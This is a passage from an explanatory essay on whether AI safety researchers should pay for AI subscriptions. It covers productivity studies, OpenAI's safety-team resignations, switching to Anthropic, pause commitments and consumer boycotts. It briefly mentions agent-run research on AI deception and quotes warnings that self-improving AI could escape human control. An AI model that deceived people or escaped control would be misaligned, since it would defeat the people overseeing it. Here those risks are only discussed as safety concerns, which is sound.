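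That comes to about 760 records each in a single month, which is good evidence that some safety researchers use these tools constantly. It is weaker evidence of how much they gained, because a model estimated the times and the sample left out everything the staff did without Claude. If Claude makes a third of someone's work three times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the whole job takes 22% less time. That would still save about 37 hours a month, far more than is needed to justify the subscription's price.

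In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace a researcher with a model, but a researcher who only wants a first draft or a bug fixed can still save a good deal of time by using one.

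### A safety study in which Claude did most of the work

In at least one published study, though, AI agents did much of the research. Wen and colleagues wanted to know how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and a weak model teaching a strong one is a stand-in for that. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could.

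Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. Claude agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results for another five days, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The task suited the agents unusually well because every attempt produced a number that showed whether it had worked. Many questions in AI safety have no such number. One LessWrong user hoped to use models to clear up confused concepts in alignment, but thought Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, probably still wasn't smart or truth-seeking enough to do it as well as a smart person. The models in the study were also small. But by August 2026, researchers had set similar agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models,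 including deception, and the agents' best methods did better than ideas from experienced humans.

The $18,000 would buy 75 years of the $20 plan, so the argument that the payment is too small to matter is weaker for people doing this kind of research. If an outside group ran the same study and paid Anthropic the full amount, the harm, using Dickens's average, would equal about $15,700 in lost donations to AI safety. The study might well be worth that, but somebody should check, which isn't necessary for a $20 monthly plan.

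### Paying to stay informed

Nick Laing makes the other half of the case, that people need to know what AI can do. This argument applies to more people than the one from productivity, because a campaigner or a civil servant may save little time with Claude but still need to know that an agent can run experiments for five days.

It does justify a smaller payment. Someone who subscribes for one month after each of four important releases a year spends $80 instead of $240, and probably learns nearly as much about what has changed. Reading about tests like METR's and Epoch's is free, though many people find it hard to take a result seriously until they have seen something like it themselves.

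Using a model a lot doesn't necessarily give people an accurate picture of it. In METR's survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, but METR's own employees, some of whom use it constantly, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the earlier experiment and corrected for the tendency to exaggerate. If so, most people would learn more from a month with the best model and an hour reading the research on it than from a year of heavy use.

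### How using AI became normal

In March 2023, lmbp called abstaining a small disadvantage. That seems to have stopped being true for much of the AI safety community within about three years.

The change has no proper baseline. *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022) was published only 19 days after ChatGPT came out, when there was no subscription to buy. Two years later, the LessWrong community's annual census included questions about AI. Of the 262 people who answered, 47% used models such as ChatGPT daily on the days they were active, and another 12% used them hourly or more. Only eight people had never used one directly. Programming was the most common use, followed by talking through a problem to clarify it and looking for new angles on research.

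That was a high rate for the time, even among people who write software. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, surveyed 1,963 Americans with programming backgrounds in early 2025 and found that 91% had used a language model for work, but only 29% did so nearly every day or more. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, and the people who fill in a LessWrong census aren't a random sample of LessWrong users. About a quarter of the census respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, so the figures are weak evidence about safety researchers in particular.

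By 2026, some people in the field were telling others to use AI. BlueDot Impact trains people who want to work on AI safety. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers with 30 hours for a project to leave all the coding to AI. ("Vibe-coding" means describing the program you want and letting a model write it.) The writer remembers feeling anxious the first time they did this, and guilty because it seemed like cheating. Ladish, in contrast, had worried in 2023 about where his $20 went. In a LessWrong discussion of AI-assisted writing, someone mentioned not using language models every day, and someone replied that this seemed like a mistake.

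The norm varies by field. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had taken up coding agents. Half of the people in METR's survey, which ran at about the same time, regularly used Claude Code. METR recruited many respondents through its staff's contacts and GitHub, a site for programmers, so they were more likely than most people to be keen on such tools. Still, someone who studies AI policy with a political scientist's methods could do without coding agents in 2026, as most of their colleagues did, while someone who runs experiments on models probably couldn't.

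### Whether they pay, and who pays for them

It's much harder to find out how many of these people pay. The LessWrong census included questions about how often people used AI and what for, but not what they spent on it, and the next year's census had no AI questions. In the comments on the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), one user suggested asking how much people pay for language models. The organiser explained that the previous year's questions had been cut because a survey expert had advised asking no more than 70 in total. METR asked its respondents about their spending, but they were technical workers in general, and most probably don't work on AI safety.

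Two questions in the LessWrong census give a very rough estimate of what AI is worth to a typical respondent. Respondents imagined that regular use of language models had been proved to make their minds less sharp, and said how many IQ points they would give up for a year's use. The median answer was 0.65. They also said how much they would pay for five extra IQ points, and the median was $20,000, or $4,000 a point. Together, these answers value a year of AI at about $2,600, more than ten times the price of a $20-a-month plan. The estimate is very rough because people's valuations were inconsistent, which the organiser had included the questions partly to test. METR got a higher figure when it asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary, though METR considers this weak evidence.

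People who would pay that much for something priced at $20 a month presumably do pay for it, or have an employer who does. Claude Code also provides some indirect evidence. Anthropic has sold it through its paid plans and its API, so nearly everyone who uses it regularly must have a subscription, an employer's account or free credits. Paid access is therefore probably common now among technical safety researchers. This doesn't show how many of them pay personally, and no survey seems to have measured that.

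Members of the public who have a paid subscription usually don't pay for it themselves. *Close Encounters of the AI Kind*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that in January 2025, 20% of American users of language models had a paid subscription but only 4% paid for it themselves. Safety organisations very likely pay for their staff too. METR's seven employees generated 5,305 records of their work and are unlikely to have paid for that much use themselves, though METR doesn't say who paid. Nobody seems to have published how much safety organisations spend on subscriptions and credits, or how much of their grant money goes on them.

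The companies have been more open about what they give away. Safety researchers who wanted to use Claude through the API once had to email Anthropic a few sentences about their plans, and in *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days. It now receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to those it rejects, according to its page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. Successful applicants usually get $1,000 in API credits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in credits, which researchers have to spend within a year.

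A thousand dollars buys a lot of chatbot use, but at $22 an hour it would pay for only about 45 of the 800 hours of agent research in the weak-teacher study. Anthropic's credits also don't work in the ordinary Claude app, so a researcher who gets them for experiments may still pay $20 a month to have Claude comment on drafts.

Anthropic has also given away subscriptions, though not especially to people who work on safety. In early 2026 it offered its $200 plan free for six months to people who maintain widely used open-source software (Willison, 2026, *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*). Later it opened 10,000 places for scientists at universities and nonprofit research institutions. A standard place is free for a year, and one with five times the usage limit costs $15 a month.

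### Needing the tool and needing to pay for it

AI's usefulness is a reason to use it, but a reason to pay for it only when paying is the best way to get access. A researcher whose employer provides Claude, or who has enough free credits, doesn't need a personal subscription for work. The people who most need to pay for themselves are students, independent researchers and people trying to move into the field, such as those on BlueDot's courses, and they are often the least able to afford it.

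If an employer pays, the AI company still gets the money, and the harm is the same as if the employee had paid. But an employer can compare the bill with what its staff produce and change supplier for everyone at once. Free credits keep money from the AI company, at least at first, but they cost it less than their face value. Companies also give away software partly because people who get used to it tend to buy it later. When a scientist's free year ends, the lab will have to start paying, find more credits or change the way it works.

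An argument that justifies using AI at work doesn't automatically justify using it for everything else. A safety researcher can reasonably say that using it to plan a holiday adds nothing to the cost of a subscription they needed anyway, but that reasoning doesn't apply if they upgrade to the $200 plan because they keep running out of messages in the evening.

### When the companies have the same tools

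The heaviest users of these tools are the companies whose work worries safety researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who defended using chatbots on LessWrong and now works at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

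Suppose that without AI tools, a dangerous system would be ten years away, and safety researchers would do ten years' work before it arrived. If the tools double everyone's pace, the system arrives in five years and safety researchers still get ten years' work done, so they are no better prepared than without the tools. But if they alone refuse to use the tools, they get only five years' work done. So it is consistent to wish that nobody had these tools and still use them every day.

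The example leaves out work that AI can't speed up. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law will still need about three years, however quickly its advisers write briefings. People who are counting on laws or treaties lose half their time and get little back. They have the strongest reason to regret the tools, though if one of them cancelled a subscription, it would slow the companies by no more than the tiny amounts already estimated.

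It also assumes that AI helps safety research and capabilities research equally. If it helps capabilities research more, the tools are bad for safety overall. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies survey their staff to compare how much AI speeds up safety teams and the teams that train new models. Agents seem to do best on tasks with a score to improve. Capabilities research has many such tasks, but the weak-teacher study shows that parts of safety research have them too. Until companies publish the comparison, outsiders can't tell which kind of research gains more.

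Safety research can also help the companies directly. Researchers developed a way to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make AI do what people want, and OpenAI then used it to turn a rather erratic text generator into ChatGPT. A method that lets a weak teacher train a strong model well might likewise help a company sell stronger models sooner. A researcher working on such a method has less reason to assume that whatever makes them more productive makes the world safer.

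### An excuse that anyone can use

Nearly everyone who pays for a chatbot finds it useful, so usefulness alone doesn't show who has a good reason to pay. One EA Forum member, who works part-time in operations at a small charity, described using ChatGPT to draft grant proposals, outline reports and shape ideas for new programmes. This may help the charity do more good. But if every charity uses ChatGPT to polish its proposals, they'll all save some time without improving their chances of getting the grant.

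People are especially bad at judging how much AI helps their own work. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed in at least two answers that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR thought that AI agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that the gain was in quantity.

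Those seven may have had no particular reason to flatter themselves, but someone who believes AI could kill everyone and wants to keep using it does. METR suggests that a future survey could take away some people's AI tools for a month instead of asking them to imagine it. A subscriber could try that for free. A safety researcher who hardly notices a month without Claude can save the $20, while one who falls several days behind has a much better reason to resubscribe than any estimate made beforehand.

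### Dependence on the companies

A month without Claude could also show people how much they depend on it. It would be awkward for a researcher to discover that they can't work without a company they might need to criticise. Anthropic reserves the right to refuse applications for credits and says it won't explain its reasons because of the volume of applications. But a researcher who hopes to apply again may still hesitate to publish something embarrassing about Claude.

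There seems to be no good evidence on whether this happens, and it would be hard to get because people rarely say they have softened a criticism. METR's record is mildly reassuring. Its staff rely heavily on Claude Code, but METR has still published reasons to doubt the gains people report from such tools, including a warning that companies' own surveys may overstate them.

A customer who pays full price doesn't have to describe a research plan to an AI company or hope that it approves, and can switch to a competitor the next month. Safety researchers who take free credits to avoid enriching the company may therefore end up more obligated to it than if they had paid $20.

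## Leaving OpenAI and paying Anthropic instead

Someone who can switch suppliers every month can also make payment depend on how the company behaves. Robert Cousineau, a LessWrong user, had done this for some time before May 2024. He told himself that people smarter than him, with similar worldviews and far more information about OpenAI, didn't think it was a horrible place, so $20 a month was probably fine. That is a sensible way for an outsider to judge a company, but it works only while the insiders stay and can speak freely.

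### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder. That November, Sutskever and three other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever and two of the others lost their board seats.

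Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get enough computing power. A few days later, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and the company soon released former employees from their promises.

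The resignations were strong evidence for anyone who relied on insiders. Suppose you had put the chance that OpenAI was reckless at 30%. You also thought the leaders of its safety team had a 50% chance of quitting and complaining if it was reckless, but only a 5% chance if it was careful. Once they quit, the chance that OpenAI is reckless becomes:

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 81%

The resignations should change your mind a lot if you think they would be rare at a careful company. The agreements made former employees' earlier silence useless as evidence about OpenAI, because people who stand to lose a fortune by speaking usually keep quiet whether the company is good or bad. Outsiders may have been wrongly reassured by that silence.

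### The people who cancelled

Cousineau stopped paying that week. In an answer to *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, he wrote that Leike and Kokotajlo had sounded "the best alarm they reasonably know how to", and that he should listen.

adekcz, who started the cancellation thread on the EA Forum, had worried about OpenAI for longer. In adekcz's view, paying while holding such beliefs had been debatable until the week before and was now "unjustifiable". adekcz suspected that the superalignment team had existed only while safety-minded people on the board had some power over Altman, and that he got rid of it once they had gone. adekcz called this a cynical reading. But a company that really wanted the team could presumably have found someone else to lead it.

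Another user, niplav, cancelled for three reasons: the superalignment team had ended, niplav didn't expect to use ChatGPT much anymore, and Claude had become available in Europe that month. Only the first reason concerns trust. Users also gave up unusually little by leaving then, since OpenAI had just released GPT-4o and made it available on the free tier. These people said clearly why they left, but it's hard to know how many would have left if they'd had to give up more. They were also a handful of forum users, and nobody seems to have counted how many others did the same.

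### Discouraging recruits

Peter McCluskey cancelled his OpenAI subscription in June 2024 and explained why in *Boycott OpenAI*. He objected to OpenAI's threats over departing employees' shares and to what he described as Altman's pattern of lying about important topics. He held AI companies to a higher standard than other companies because they might gain unusual power.

McCluskey didn't expect to hurt OpenAI's revenue, because he thought a boycott was unlikely to get enough attention. He hoped instead to discourage good researchers from working there unless it clearly reformed, for example by firing Altman. He thought a few researchers' decisions about working there could determine whether OpenAI led the field in five years or was a distant third.

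This plan is better than it may sound. If a researcher is worth $1 million a year to OpenAI, losing that person costs it as much as losing more than 4,000 subscribers on the $20 plan. But OpenAI can hire someone else, so it loses only the difference in value between the two researchers. McCluskey's cancelled subscription did almost nothing by itself to influence recruits, since they could learn about it only by reading his post. He could have written the post and kept paying, though it might have persuaded fewer people.

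He also had an argument for recruits who didn't care about ethics. OpenAI paid its staff partly in an unusual kind of equity, which was valuable only if they could trust the company to treat them fairly. After the threats, employees had good reason to wonder how much of OpenAI's future profits they would ever receive.

Researchers did move in the direction McCluskey wanted. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. OpenAI had more engineers to lose, and Anthropic was growing fast, so this doesn't show that criticism of OpenAI caused the moves. Many of those who left OpenAI also joined another company building the most capable AI it could. McCluskey wouldn't have minded, since he encouraged good researchers to join Google DeepMind and was trying to change which company led more than how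 fast the field moved.

### Why Claude was easy to switch to

McCluskey was comfortable paying for Claude. He thought Anthropic was a good deal more ethical than OpenAI, but said his evidence was too weak to support any stronger conclusion. adekcz also subscribed to Claude and trusted Anthropic much more than OpenAI, but was ready to drop Claude if Anthropic didn't meet their expectations on safety.

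When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored about as well as OpenAI's best model on most benchmarks, one LessWrong user switched, reasoning that a more ethical company was worth a small loss of quality. Commenters under McCluskey's post noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, seemed to beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks, and one reader who tried Claude because of the post found it mostly better than ChatGPT. The two plans cost the same, so switching meant little more than losing some saved settings and getting used to a new website. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) said that leaving for ethical reasons involved trade-offs but "no longer means giving up capability".

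The belief that Anthropic was more ethical came partly from its history. Dario Amodei and about ten colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 because they thought they could do better safety work together. Leike joined two weeks after resigning from OpenAI, so anyone who followed Cousineau's rule of trusting well-informed insiders had a good reason to prefer Claude.

*Habryka's Shortform Feed* soon reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked departing staff not to criticise it. Anthropic replied that it had included such terms by default in severance agreements but had begun removing them, and that nobody had ever risked losing earned shares by criticising the company. This was milder than OpenAI's practice, since giving up some severance pay is much easier than giving up most of what your family owns. But it still made the silence of Anthropic's former employees less reassuring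 than it had seemed.

One commenter thought it was bad that the public had to guess which AI developer was the most responsible, and suggested writing to politicians instead, giving the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans. The companies' responses to the bill also gave customers a way to compare them. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting several, told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. He vetoed the bill in September 2024.

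### A good substitute is also a strong competitor

Claude was an easy replacement for ChatGPT only because Anthropic had built one of the best models in the world. A company that stayed well behind the frontier might have been safer to support, but few people would have switched to it. As Claude improves, users give up less by switching, but their money is also more likely to go to a leader in the AI race.

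In 2023 a LessWrong commenter argued that Anthropic had already made the AI race worse. Almost no other company had released anything as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken longer over each new release. The commenter was suspicious of the usual reply, that somebody else would have done it anyway, because each serious competitor also shows investors that competing is possible. This was a good argument in 2023, but it's a weaker reason to avoid Claude today, because Google and several Chinese companies would still push OpenAI to release models quickly if Anthropic vanished.

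Michael Dickens counts his own payments for Claude as harmful, and JBlack refuses on principle to pay any company in the AI race. But a dollar may do less harm at one company than at another, and the benefit of switching depends on that difference. Below, the harm of a dollar paid to OpenAI is 1 and the harm of a dollar paid to Anthropic is k.

| If k is | Switching from $20 ChatGPT to $20 Claude | Switching to the $200 Claude plan |
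|---|---|---|
| 1 | changes nothing | does ten times the harm |
| 0.5 | halves the harm | does five times the harm |
| 0 | removes the harm | removes the harm |
| below 0 | does some good | does ten times as much good |

Cancelling without switching removes the harm whatever k is. So someone who could manage with the free tier, or with nothing, has no reason to buy Claude instead unless they think k is below zero or the tool is useful enough to be worth some harm. For someone who will pay one of the two companies regardless, switching to Anthropic reduces the harm as long as k is below 1.

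The amount of money each company attracts doesn't make k smaller than 1. In the late-2026 figures, each dollar of Anthropic's revenue came with rather more new capital than each dollar of OpenAI's, though that difference probably means little. The case for paying for Claude instead has to be that Anthropic uses its money or position better.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, gives several ways it might. Commercial success gives a company influence over policy, Anthropic has probably pushed its competitors to improve some of their safety practices, and its models are less prone to everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's. If those benefits are large enough, k could even be negative, and a Claude subscription would do a little good. But CA23 thinks the overall strategy is deeply flawed. In CA23's account, Anthropic hopes to get ahead, then pause and use its lead to make AI safe,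 but CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

Influence also helps only if the company uses it well. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, whose weekly AI news summaries many people on these forums read, discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted to regulate AI. He found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on. It would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than passing no bill.

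Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic is probably the most useful one for a customer. He thinks it can be the best available choice and still not be good enough. A customer only needs to believe it is the best choice to prefer Claude to ChatGPT. To think that paying Anthropic makes the world safer, they also need to believe that Anthropic's methods can solve the problem.

### February 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their technology without restriction. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and his administration designated the company a "supply-chain risk". OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

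Many people then left ChatGPT for Claude. By Monday, March 2, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to QOSHE's *A ChatGPT boycott push has sent Anthropic’s Claude soaring* (2026). Some people also started paying for it. In the comments on *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt*, Hazem Hassan said he had moved from ChatGPT Plus to Claude Pro. He thought moving $20 a month from OpenAI to Anthropic was probably good and very unlikely to be bad. But he admitted that seeing so many prompts to consider it had really convinced him, which he called "not very rational". Nick Laing wrote that Anthropic's refusal had hugely improved his opinion of it.

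Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion, first because of Claude Code's popularity and then because of the wave of support after the dispute. Customers like Hassan can't have contributed much. A million people moving to the $20-a-month plan would have added $240 million a year, about 1% of the increase. Over the same period Anthropic seems to have overtaken OpenAI, which was earning about $24 billion a year, although the two companies count revenue differently. Someone who switched to Claude in the spring of 2026 was therefore probably moving money to the market leader, rather than to a smaller rival as in 2024.

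The refusal was good evidence about Anthropic's character, because the company risked losing a large customer and angered a government that could do it a lot of damage. But the stand was narrower than some supporters may have thought. Another commenter in the same thread pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defence. A company that takes a brave stand on surveillance may also still be reckless about building systems that nobody can control.

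On that second danger, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had since 2023 committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). It argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its competitors carried on. Critics on the EA Forum had already accused it of quietly weakening the policy, for example by removing a promise to plan for pauses.

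For someone who worries mainly about extinction, Anthropic's decision to give up its pause commitments matters more than its refusal, because the commitments concerned whether it would build the next model, while the refusal concerned how the government could use existing ones. People were signing up for Claude in large numbers just as Anthropic gave up the promise that most directly addressed the risk of extinction, though many of them probably cared more about surveillance or disliked Trump.

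adekcz's plan to abandon Anthropic if it disappointed them would have been easier to follow with a list of what would count as a disappointment. A subscriber who had written down "keeps its promise to pause" in 2024 would have cancelled in February 2026. One who had written down "stands up to the government" would have been delighted. Without such a list, it's easy to remember the good news about a company whose product you use every day and to explain away the rest.

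### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. The Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei had signed. The new statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

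*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included winners of the Nobel Prize, the Fields Medal and the Turing Award, as well as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Christopher Kutz, a philosopher who writes about complicity. But some signatories had quite different reasons to dislike Anthropic. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The signatories' range of views is impressive, but a customer can't tell from the list how dangerous each of them thinks Anthropic is, or why.

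The Center for AI Safety's statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) mainly criticizes the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and what it does. It doesn't call on anyone to stop paying for Claude. It doesn't rank Anthropic below OpenAI either, since its introduction describes Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing. A person could agree with all of it and still choose Claude over ChatGPT. Rutger Bregman, who earlier in the year had urged people to quit ChatGPT, also signed it, but we can't tell from his signature what he would advise those who had moved to Claude.

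The statement is a bigger problem for someone who pays for Claude because they believe Anthropic is safe. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed the statement, made a more detailed complaint the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). AI companies' leaders say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares wasn't confident that this was wrong, but he argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also has to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it.

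Soares thought Amodei was failing at this. In September, a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. Amodei started talking about Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. Customers who judge a company by what departing insiders do, as Cousineau did, now have to judge Anthropic the same way.

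### Should a careful company stop on its own?

The underlying question is whether a company that takes the danger seriously should keep building AI at all. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander argued against what he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander defined it as the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if others keep racing, and that their employees should quit.

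Alexander and his critics would both prefer a global pause, but they disagree about what to do in case it never happens. Alexander thinks humanity's chances would then depend largely on careful companies being far enough ahead to slow down near the end and make their AI safe before a careless competitor catches up. If the careful companies stop now, they won't be in a position to do that.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that the fallback matters. But he thinks most actions that help bring about a pause also help the fallback, and that a reasonable amount of quitting and protest probably improves the chances of both. He argues that resignations obviously work when people explain them publicly. The cancellations of May 2024 are a small example. Within days of Leike and Kokotajlo leaving OpenAI, Cousineau, who had never worked there, changed his mind about the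 company.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He had learned from Alexander's own early writing to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He argued that racing ahead because you are the good guys fails this test, since nearly everyone thinks they are the good guys. Buterin thinks Alexander's plan is wiser in tone but much the same as the openly domineering plan favoured by people who want America to win the AI race.

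*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the comparisons Alexander made in reply. He thinks both main American parties are bad but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he wouldn't tell good people to stop donating to them. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask arms manufacturers to stop supplying Ukraine. Pace answers by imagining a social network so addictive that its users are dying. A second group builds an equally deadly network and plans to fix it once everybody has joined. Pace asks whether he should join the second network or condemn both.

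The comparisons differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine would still exist after a Ukrainian victory, and so would America after a Democratic one, but everyone on Pace's second network may die before its owners fix it. Which comparison fits better depends largely on whether a careful company could make superintelligent AI safe before its competitors catch up. If CA23 is right that the lead would be less than a month, Pace's does.

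None of this is about customers. Alexander's definition and the main claims Mowshowitz answers cover companies, their employees and countries. Buterin's summary of the plan he opposes is about what companies do. Donating to a party or joining a social network is a bit like buying a subscription, but neither Alexander nor Pace makes that comparison.

Alexander's and Buterin's arguments are also hard to apply to individual subscribers. Alexander fears that if a careful company stopped, a careless one would take the lead, but cancelling a Claude subscription wouldn't cause that. A subscriber can therefore accept his view and still cancel. Subscribers who agree with Buterin can't expect to stop anything by cancelling.

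In 2024, McCluskey recommended criticism of Altman by Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher. Irving thinks Alexander was attacking the weakest kind of pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that a company stop its research on more capable models for a while, and start again if nobody follows. The company would keep its researchers and move them to alignment and to improving its products. Irving doesn't discuss subscribers, but such a company would still have something to sell them, and much less of their money would go towards building a more dangerous model.

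## Organised boycotts, and whether they can work

Brendan Long, who sees no harm in an ordinary subscription, said he might think differently about a boycott big enough for OpenAI to notice. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, so about 2.1 million people would have to cancel the $20-a-month plan to cut it by 1%. The people who argue about this on the forums are too few to do that alone. If all 8,000 people who got the EA Forum's weekly digest in 2023 had been paying for ChatGPT and cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost as much as it now takes in every 20 minutes.

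A smaller boycott might still work through bad publicity. In *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, lmbp gave the example of ArtStation, a website where artists show their work. In 2022, artists there posted images protesting against AI-generated art, and ArtStation drew more criticism by taking them down. According to one reply, by March 2023 the images were back, sellers had to label AI-generated work, and artists could mark their own work as off limits for AI training. If the protest led to these changes, it did so by embarrassing the site rather than by withholding money.

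A large group can also make demands, by telling OpenAI what would bring all its members back. When one person cancels, OpenAI can't easily tell whether they object to its conduct, prefer Claude or are short of money, and it wouldn't change a policy for $20 a month anyway.

### How to organise one

When Peter McCluskey gave up ChatGPT in June 2024, a commenter on LessWrong hoped a well-known person or organisation would lead a large boycott of OpenAI. It would have a plan for recruiting people and reaching the press, a list of specific grievances, and a time limit of perhaps a month. The commenter thought the signal would matter far more than the lost revenue, so a month would achieve most of what a permanent boycott could.

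Nobody falls far behind in a month, so the time limit answers two objections to boycotts. Zach Stein-Perlman objected that they mainly hurt the people who take part. Someone had also told lmbp that boycotters would fall behind, become irrelevant and finally disappear, much as people who quit social media had taken their good reasons for quitting with them. But OpenAI could wait for the boycott to end, because it would know the end date and would lose only $2 million if 100,000 people left the $20 plan for a month.

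*OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, another LessWrong post from 2024, proposed a petition with no fixed end. Each signer would choose what OpenAI had to do before they would pay again. The post took most of its demands from the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to criticise their employers, an anonymous way to report dangers, and protection from retaliation. The letter's fourth point would have protected employees who went public with confidential information after other channels failed. The post called that point arguably "a bridge too far" and suggested making it optional.

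Letting people choose their own conditions for returning makes it easier to recruit them, but it also lets the company divide them. Suppose 100,000 people sign, of whom 60,000 will return if OpenAI lets its staff speak freely and 40,000 will return only if Sam Altman leaves. OpenAI can make the easier concession and win back most of them, leaving a much smaller boycott. The alternative is a single list of demands, which would probably attract fewer people.

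The post argued that subscribers had a lot of leverage because most of OpenAI's revenue came from individuals paying $20 a month. But OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses.

Both plans ask the first people to act before they know whether anyone will follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) avoided this problem when it invited people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty against superintelligent AI. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people sign it, because MIRI thinks a small march can send the wrong message. When the pledge page's designer appealed for more names in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, 711 people had signed. One reader doubted that small protests do any harm, and pointed out that Greta Thunberg was alone when she began her school strike for the climate at 15.

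A boycott could work the same way, with nobody giving up ChatGPT until two million others had promised to. That would suit someone like Long, who could keep paying until enough people had promised. But organisers can't check who has really cancelled a subscription, as they can count people at a march.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the boycott that finally reached a large public, began in early 2026 and had little to do with extinction. A group of democracy activists started it after news came out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting Donald Trump. The activists thought the donation should have been a much bigger story. Their first Instagram post got 20 million views, according to *Raving Against the Machine*, their interview with Psst.org.

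The activists also objected that the US immigration agency ICE was using a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés, and that OpenAI had helped to launch a $125 million political fund that attacked politicians who wanted to regulate AI. The QuitGPT website also listed emotional dependence on chatbots, advertising, the environmental cost of data centres and OpenAI's retreat from its nonprofit mission. At the end of February, OpenAI took the Pentagon contract after Anthropic's refusal, and the campaign grew quickly.

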